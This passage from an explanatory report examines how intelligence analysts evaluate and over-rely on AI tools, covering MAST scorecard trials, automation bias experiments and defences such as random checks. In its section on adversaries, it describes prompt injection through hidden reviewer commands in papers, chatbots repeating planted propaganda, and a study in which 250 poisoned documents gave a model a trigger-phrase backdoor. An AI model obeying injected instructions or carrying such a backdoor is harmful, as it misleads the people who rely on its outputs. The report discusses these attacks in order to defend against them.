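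*PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes the design procedure behind READIT. A team first decides what the tool should do and what MAST scores it should achieve. It then chooses features, asks outsiders to rate mock-ups, and builds and tests a prototype, going back a step whenever the results fall short.

The team's first design was for monitoring social media. Forty-three online participants, who watched a demonstration but did not use the tool, rated the richer version higher on eight of the nine standards. But pilot participants and project advisers doubted that the team could turn it into a credible prototype for real analysts. One problem was the lack of a suitable dataset. The team switched to a different task for which data already existed. This suggests that a design can score well on MAST before anyone knows whether it will work.

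Twenty-three DHS intelligence analysts tested the final version, 11 with the richer tool and 12 with the plain one. They had about an hour to search fictional news articles for a terrorist threat to an invented city and write a 250-word report. The articles included several false leads. Four researchers then scored each report against the known answer.

The other tool, Facewise, compares a passport-style photograph with a picture of a traveller and recommends whether to treat them as the same person. In this experiment, 146 airport security officers judged 80 pairs of faces, half of them difficult. Each officer answered before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their own. The richer version also showed the AI's confidence, warned of expired or altered documents, and offered details about the AI's training data.

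Participants scored each MAST item from 1 to 4 instead of 0 to 3, so totals ran from 9 to 36. These were the averages:

| | READIT, richer | READIT, plain | Facewise, richer | Facewise, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST total (9 to 36) | 27.8 | 19.9 | 26.5 | 21.0 |
| General trust (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the tool's purpose (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Performance | Report score 2.8 | Report score 3.3 | 77% correct | 75% correct |

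The richer versions clearly got higher MAST totals, but the effect on trust was less clear. Salehi and colleagues report five trust scores for each tool, some of which overlap. For READIT, only trust in the tool's purpose differed significantly between versions (p = 0.013), and for Facewise, only general trust did (p = 0.023). All ten scores were higher for the richer versions, so the added features probably raised trust somewhat.

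Performance did not differ significantly for either tool (p = 0.51 for READIT and 0.10 for Facewise). The READIT result is weak evidence either way, because so few analysts took part. The average report scored about 3, and a rough 95 percent interval calculated from the published averages and spreads runs from about 2 points worse with the richer version to 1 point better. Facewise had many more participants, and the same calculation gives a range from slightly worse to 4 or 5 percentage points better, so the features may have helped the officers a little. The features also increased the officers' average time from 11.3 seconds to 13.3.

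On average, neither group of officers did better than the algorithm alone. The algorithm was right about 60 percent of the time on difficult pairs and more than 95 percent on easy ones, so an officer who accepted every recommendation would have been right about 78 percent of the time. To do better, officers needed to recognise which of its answers were wrong, and the extra information does not seem to have helped them do so often enough.

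One of READIT's added features, a diagram that showed topics as bubbles, may have misled some analysts. Salehi and colleagues suspect that they thought a larger bubble meant a more important topic. The size actually showed how normal the topic was, and the analysts were looking for something abnormal. A diagram like this could raise a visualization score while leading analysts to the wrong articles.

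Cohen and colleagues briefly mention a later analysis of face matching, in which how people interacted with the AI helped to explain when features of this kind improved decisions. That seems plausible, since people have to open a details page for it to improve their decisions.

### What the ratings measure

People who gave a tool a high MAST score also tended to trust it. Salehi and colleagues take this agreement with established trust questionnaires as support for MAST. But the same people filled in both kinds of questionnaire after using the tool, so a generally good or bad impression of it could have affected all their answers.

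The MAST questions also came with descriptions of the version each person had used. For example, the description of plain READIT told users that the tool could not show alternative results, and they then rated how well it showed them. Salehi and colleagues anticipate the objection that a tool built to the scorecard will naturally score well on it. They answer that independent users gave the ratings, which shows that outsiders could recognise the differences but not that the differences matter.

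Users of the same version also disagreed with one another. The 12 analysts with the plain READIT gave it an average of 2.50 for sourcing, with a standard deviation of 1.17. The figures would be the same if three analysts had chosen each of the four possible scores. Trained assessors with a detailed checklist might agree more closely, but an agency should test that before it compares scores that different assessors gave different tools.

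The most serious gap is that the experiments did not measure whether people trusted the tools at the right times, as Salehi and colleagues acknowledge. Higher trust could mean that the richer versions raised acceptance of right and wrong outputs alike, as the reassuring badge did in the earlier example. It could also mean that they helped users somewhat with particular cases, but too little for these experiments to detect.

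Facewise could help answer this, because each officer gave an answer before seeing the AI's. Researchers could compare the two versions on relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, the measures described earlier. READIT is harder to assess because it does not recommend an answer. Researchers could instead plant unsupported sentences in its summaries and count how many of them analysts repeat in their reports.

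Some features matter even if they don't improve decisions on their own. An analyst with the plain READIT never saw the original article, so she could not check a summary against it. In the rule for deciding when to check, a missing source link can reduce the chance of finding an error to almost zero. A feature score can show whether a check is possible, but finding out whether analysts make the check and whether it helps requires observing them.

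### Whether a language model can meet the standards

The 2024 Belfer Center paper on tradecraft examined what a language model would have to do to meet two of the standards: distinguishing underlying information from assumptions and judgments, and analyzing alternatives. The paper covers these two because they seemed easy to test with a simple tool and a sample of documents.

Its example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy who drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and then pulled over. A model that writes only that he "drove evasively" has replaced the evidence with an interpretation. To meet the distinguishing standard, the model should list what the team saw, cite the report, and quote any wording it copies. It could then add that such driving may indicate an attempt to avoid surveillance, with a source for that claim. If a later report shows somebody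 else was driving, the model should revise its conclusion.

To meet the standard on alternatives, the model should offer another plausible explanation, state the assumptions behind it, and explain why it is less convincing than the main one. The paper proposed this test but did not report results, so it shows what a model would have to do to pass but not whether any model does.

Later experiments help answer parts of the question, although they did not grade models against ICD 203. A summary with misplaced numbers, like those in the 2026 study of AI-written papers, could separate facts from judgments perfectly and cite a source for every fact, yet still get the facts wrong. The 2025 experiment with hints gives analysts reason to be as cautious about a model's reasons for rejecting an alternative as about the rest of its written reasoning.

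A good test would also measure what analysts do with the alternatives. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and its alternative is correct for 10 of the 20 it gets wrong. If an analyst switches to the alternative in 6 of those 10 cases, but also switches from a right answer to a wrong one in 6 of the 80, she still ends up with 80 correct answers. The model has met the standard, but its alternatives have not improved her accuracy.

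The CIA plans to use AI to compare its own analysts' drafts with the tradecraft standards. Software should be good at catching faults of form, such as a missing confidence level or a sentence that states both confidence and likelihood. It is harder to decide whether an alternative is plausible or a source supports a claim. An analyst could therefore correct everything the software flags and still submit a report with a main judgment that is wrong.

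The Belfer Center paper also recommended adding a rule to ICD 203 that analysts using generative AI must rely on their independent judgment and be able to explain it. The rule would make clear who is responsible for the analysis, but it would be hard to enforce because an analyst who has read a model's draft may no longer know what she would have concluded without it. The paper recognises this difficulty. Writing down a brief judgment before seeing the draft would help, at least on the most important questions.

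### Using a scorecard to buy tools

The best argument for MAST is that analysts already know its vocabulary. A developer may think of "explainability" as a technical property of a model, while an analyst wants to know whether she can separate the evidence from the software's inference. MAST gives both a common list to work through. Blasch and colleagues gave one of the tools they scored a low rating on alternatives, and treated this as a reason for its developers and users to discuss whether the work required any.

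A purchaser can use the same list to question vendors. If a vendor calls a summarising tool "transparent", she can ask to see the link from a sentence to its source, the date of the evidence, and what the tool does when two reports disagree. Broad principles such as fairness and accountability are less useful for this, because a vendor can endorse them without showing the product.

But if contracts depend on the total score, vendors will probably add whatever features earn points most cheaply, such as charts and long information pages. Blasch and colleagues acknowledge that transparency can raise costs, complicate the display and slow a system down. Even for human authors, following the standards is different from being right. The Belfer Center paper credits this distinction to Welton Chang, who has written about assessing analysts' performance.

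MAST therefore seems more useful as a checklist than as a ranking. An agency could ignore the total score and set a minimum for each standard that matters to the task, so that a good map can't make up for missing sources. It could then have its own analysts test the remaining tools, using outputs it knows to be right or wrong, and buy the one with which they make the fewest serious mistakes. Cohen and colleagues encourage design teams to measure decisions in this way, but they judged READIT a success because it met its goals for functions and MAST scores. That was reasonable for a research prototype, but an agency buying a tool for real analysis should also require evidence that analysts make better decisions with it.

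## How overreliance on opaque outputs becomes a vulnerability

A tool that passes an agency's tests can still become a weakness. Analysts who have seen it work well tend to check it less. If they also can't see how it reaches its results, they may not notice when it starts to fail, and an adversary has a reason to make it fail.

### When people stop looking for evidence

Automation bias, which some Central Command staff may have shown before the Minab strike, leads to two kinds of error. An analyst makes an error of commission if she reports a fuel truck as a launcher because the detector flagged it, and an error of omission if she overlooks a launcher because the detector did not flag it.

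People skip checks more often when they are busy or when checking takes effort. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found the tendency especially strong under heavy mental workload. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, and those who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer.

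A good past record has a similar effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Relying on an accurate system without checking it can still be reasonable. Suppose one detector's flags are right 99 times in 100, so an analyst stops checking them, and 10 false flags in every 1,000 reach her reports. Another detector's flags are right 90 times in 100. She checks all of them and recognises 80 percent of the false ones, so 20 in every 1,000 reach her reports. She passes on fewer errors with the first detector, even though she doesn't check it.

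Unchecked flags become a vulnerability when conditions change. If an adversary starts parking decoys in the open and the first detector's accuracy falls to 60 percent, 400 of every 1,000 flags will be false, and the analyst who has stopped checking will include all 400 in her reports. If she had kept checking, and the decoys were no harder to recognise than other false flags, only 80 would have reached her reports.

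Automation bias may also be weaker among professionals than many experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and no evidence in four. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their jobs.

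### Identifying aircraft in seven seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants learned to look at the wings and tail and practised five times with feedback. They then completed ten rounds, each giving them either 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft with some of its features hidden.

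After answering, most participants received a recommendation from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The adviser was described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was randomly right or wrong.

Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with some background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Harder rounds raised switching by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by a little under 2. People who got every practice round right switched 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

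Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That is plausible, but their curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. It therefore shows who is easiest for AI to influence, which is not quite the same as who relies too much on it.

Kahn and colleagues compared responses to right and wrong AI advice in a follow-up with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The comparison group was 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the survey group. The totals behind these percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. As a share of wrong recommendations only, the figures are about 8 and 18 percent, close to the paper's regression estimates.

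The cadets' training may explain the difference, but they also had higher practice scores, and the two surveys were three years apart. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and background in AI.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, which would make distrust the more common fault. That figure is probably a miscount, because it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it. The 702 members of the public had five easy rounds each, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, which gives about 1,560 rounds. The paper's total is 1,592, so it seems to cover every easy round with AI advice. The advice was correct in about 800 of those rounds, and the paper counts 718 as rejections. All 718 could be rejections only if participants had started with the wrong answer about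 90 percent of the time, but they got half of their practice rounds right.

### Adopting an answer with little scrutiny

In the aircraft experiments, everyone had to answer before seeing the advice. People seem to resist a chatbot's advice much less when they can ask for it before answering. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people across three experiments puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with equal confidence.

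In the first experiment, participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones, a difference of only 13 points. People without the chatbot solved 46 percent of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71 percent when the chatbot's answer was right and 32 percent when it was wrong. They were also more confident (77 percent versus 65), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption "cognitive surrender".

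Shaw and Nave found that a 30-second limit on each puzzle made people less accurate, but they found no reliable evidence that it made people worse at choosing which answers to follow. Time pressure may therefore do more harm by leaving people no time to check answers than by making them more trusting.

An AI answer can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 percent of the time when they worked alone and 6 percent when they could consult an AI. In a replication, the rate fell from 44 to 3 percent. In another experiment, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to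 10 percent.

The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong, so these results don't show that AI makes people less accurate in general. They do suggest a danger for intelligence work, where the best answer is sometimes that the evidence can't settle the question. If the last usable image of a garrison is a month old, an official who asks whether the launchers have left needs to be told that the evidence doesn't show either way, but a drafting program will usually produce an answer anyway.

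### Weak evidence in a professional format

A fluent answer is more persuasive when it is formatted like expert work. In *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, Ashton (2026) uses "confidence laundering" to mean presenting weak evidence as rigorous analysis in a sophisticated format that readers trust. This can happen unintentionally, because the analyst usually believes the method is sound and the software supplies the tables and technical vocabulary automatically.

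In one of Ashton's hypothetical examples, a state education agency asks an AI system to evaluate a reading programme. The system's report shows a statistically significant improvement, with suitable diagnostic tests and a confident interpretation. But the state changed its reading test in the year the programme began, so the improvement, though calculated correctly, reflects the new test rather than the programme. A school board can't tell from the report that the evaluation is invalid.

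A drafting program can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the only evidence that a group of launchers has left is an informant who heard it from somebody else. If an analyst describes this evidence in two sentences, its weakness is obvious. A drafting program can turn it into a key judgment with endnotes, an alternative hypothesis and the phrase "moderate confidence", which a language model can generate without assessing the sources. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on such tools, criticizes most papers for treating the drafting of an "intelligence-shaped document" as equivalent to producing verified intelligence. None of the papers it covers measured whether the tools led to better decisions.

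Ashton's account is mainly an argument based on invented cases and earlier research on overconfident models and trusting users. Measuring how much the format contributes would require an experiment that varied the format and kept the evidence constant.

One of Ashton's real examples is a widely repeated statistic that language models are 34 percent more likely to use words such as "definitely" when they are wrong. Ashton traced it from a 2026 industry publication to a 2025 website, which credited "MIT research" and gave no further source. A reader who found the number in both places might have thought that two sources confirmed it.

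### One report counted twice

The effect of that mistake can be calculated. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the launchers left or stayed, so the odds that they left are 1 to 1. She then receives a report that is four times as likely to appear if they left as if they stayed. This raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. A second, independent report of the same strength multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent.

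If the second report only repeats the first, the right figure is still 80 percent. An analyst who doesn't know about the repetition will expect to be wrong about 6 times in 100 but will be wrong about 20 times.

Reports can also overlap in part. Two officers who interview the same informant separately will both pass on his mistakes, but each may correct something the other misheard. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a standard formula for such cases. If k reports have normally distributed errors of the same size, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two, the reports are worth

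k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, two reports are worth 1.33, and no number of them is worth more than two. Starting from even odds, with reports that would each multiply the odds by four, the analyst should reach these probabilities:

| Number of reports | Independent | Half-correlated (ρ = 0.5) | All from one source (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 86% | 80% |
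| 3 | 98% | 89% | 80% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 93% | 80% |

The middle column also shows that an analyst can discount correlated reports too much. If she counted ten half-correlated reports as one, she would be 80 percent confident when the evidence justified 93 percent.

Software makes shared origins harder to see. Suppose a program summarises the informant's report, and someone saves the summary in a database. A month later, another program searches the database, finds both the report and the summary, and drafts a sentence saying that, according to "multiple reports", the launchers left. Once somebody files that draft, the next search will find three documents, all based on the one informant. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) calls this inadvertent reuse "data incest" and notes that people tend to neglect shared sources even when they know about them.

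Cautious wording doesn't necessarily stop a falsehood from spreading. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models wrote articles over five rounds, in one version drawing on articles from earlier rounds. Three quarters of the outside material supported a false account. Repeated writing could turn a direct assertion into a report of what others claimed, but keep everything a later writer needed to repeat the falsehood. An analyst might take "several accounts suggest" as a sign of careful sourcing when the phrase is a by-product of rewriting.

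### How an adversary can use it

An adversary who knows what analysts accept without checking can target it. The most direct method is to plant false material where software collects data. If a program treats each website as a separate source, one story copied to ten websites will look like ten independent reports. With the figures in the table, counting them as independent would put the probability at over 99.9 percent when it should be 80 percent.

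In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported on the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian propaganda. In NewsGuard's tests, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Later that year, researchers writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* put the figure at about 5 percent. They found that chatbots cited the network mainly on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. This is more alarming for intelligence analysts than for the public, because analysts often ask about obscure places and events.

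Planted text can also contain instructions to the software, a technique called indirect prompt injection. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia found 17 draft research papers with hidden commands, in white or tiny type, for any AI system that reviewed them. Some were instructions to give only positive reviews. The trick depended on reviewers having a language model read the paper and passing on its verdict. A hostile intelligence service could use the same trick against an analyst who relies on a model to summarise forty thousand documents.

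An adversary can also corrupt the data a model learns from. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) warned about this for military systems before language models were widely used. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could make a language model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a particular phrase. The model otherwise worked normally. Roughly the same number of documents was enough for models of very different sizes. Gibberish is easy to notice, and the experiment didn't show that so few documents could make a model give false but believable answers about launchers.

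An adversary can also imitate the cues that analysts trust, for example by giving a forged document a plausible report number, a recent date and the name of a reliable source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changed how much weight models gave to evidence even when nothing confirmed the claim. Models also adopted false information more readily when it matched an answer they already treated as plausible. This resembles the weakness that concerns Ellison in analysts, who may give too little scrutiny to outputs they expected. A forger therefore has the best chance of success with a false claim that fits both the analyst's expectations and the answers the model already treats as plausible.

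These cases involve public chatbots, academic reviewing and test models. An intelligence agency that discovered such an attack on its own software would probably keep it secret, so a lack of public cases would be poor evidence that none has occurred.

### Losing the ability to check

Long reliance on a tool may leave people less able to notice its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, cited by Shaw and Nave, of doctors in Poland who used AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in about 28 percent of patients before their clinics introduced the tool and about 22 percent afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the drop.

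Ashton also cites a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which found that AI help impaired learning when people did not engage with the task themselves. Impaired learning may be the bigger risk for new analysts, who would miss the chance to learn a skill their older colleagues already have. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) warns that such erosion of skill goes unnoticed until it matters, but the experiments it describes were too short to measure this.

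As an analyst loses skill, she also has less reason to check. Under the earlier assumptions, if she recognises 80 percent of false flags, a 15-minute check on a flag with an 88 percent chance of being right prevents an average loss of 29 minutes, so she should make it. If she recognises only 40 percent, the check prevents an average loss of about 14 minutes, which is less time than it takes. She would be right to skip it, but she would then get even less practice.

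An agency that relies on software can lose the people needed to do the work by hand, as well as the skill. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the targeting performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. The comparison doesn't measure how many mistakes each group would have caught, and 20 people could not redo the work by hand if they came to doubt the software.

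### What might help

Asking people to decide before they see a machine's advice reduces overreliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). It also leaves a record of what the analyst thought, so her reliance on the machine can be measured. It does not eliminate overreliance, since everyone in the aircraft experiments answered first and members of the public still followed about 18 percent of wrong recommendations. It is impractical for a thousand images, but an analyst could do it for the main judgment of a report.

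Feedback seems to help more than urging people to be careful. Shaw and Nave paid some participants a bonus for each right answer and immediately told them whether they were right. These participants rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the control group, and still followed 92 percent of its right ones. The gap between how often they followed right answers and how often they followed wrong ones was about 35 points, compared with 8 in the control group. In the film experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues offered money without feedback after each answer. People consulted the AI less and got more answers right, but even with reminders before every question, they declined to answer only 8 percent of the time, up from 2 percent. Analysts seldom learn quickly whether they were right, so an agency would have to supply feedback through exercises or old cases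 with known outcomes.

Random checks of accepted outputs make an analyst's behaviour harder to exploit. If she checks only low-confidence flags, an adversary needs only to produce decoys that score high. Suppose she also checks a random 10 percent of the flags she would otherwise accept, and recognises 80 percent of the false ones. A single decoy then has a 92 percent chance of escaping. If the adversary uses 20, the chance that all of them escape is 0.92²⁰, or about 19 percent. Random checks are therefore a reasonable defence against a campaign of many decoys, but they work poorly against a single well-chosen deception.

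For a single important claim, an independent second source is better. A satellite image can confirm an informant's report about the launchers because his mistakes don't affect the camera. A second language model that searches the same database confirms very little. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* makes this point about AI agents that share a model family or a collection of documents. The analyst should trace both sources to their origins before she multiplies the odds, because sometimes both come from the same source.

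A stopping rule sets out in advance what would make an analyst stop relying on a tool. Without a number fixed beforehand, it is easy to explain away each failure as bad luck. For the desert detector, whose flags are false 5 times in 100, an agency might check 50 flags at random each month and suspend acceptance of unchecked flags if 7 or more are false. If the checkers recognise every false flag, a detector working normally would trigger the rule about once in 80 months, while one whose false flags had risen to 20 in 100 would trigger it in about 90 percent of months.

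Ashton similarly proposes that analysts doing written analysis state, before they start, what result would count against their conclusion. Ashton admits that this isn't enough, because analysts can still ask the AI whether their data meet the conditions and get the reassuring answer they seem to want. Somebody else should make that check. The case for random checks and stopping rules in intelligence work rests on arithmetic, so an agency that adopts them should measure whether they reduce the errors in its reports.

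### What distrust costs

Every one of these remedies takes time, and some will make analysts reject correct outputs. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the chatbot was wrong about half the time and people followed most of its mistakes, but those with it still solved about 51 percent of the puzzles on average, compared with 46 percent for those without it. If people behaved the same way however reliable the chatbot was, it would help if it was right more than about 36 percent of the time. The 36 percent figure counts every mistake equally, which an agency deciding whether to issue a warning could not do.

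Both overreliance on automated systems and misplaced distrust of them have contributed to deaths in military operations. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of US Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice had favoured the automated settings. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

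People often abandon useful tools because of false alarms, which gives an adversary another way to hide his launchers. He can park obvious decoys in the desert until analysts tire of the detector and ignore its flags. If 95 of every 100 flags had been real launchers before the decoys appeared, the analysts would now miss most of what he wanted to hide, and he would not have needed to fool the software about any real launcher.
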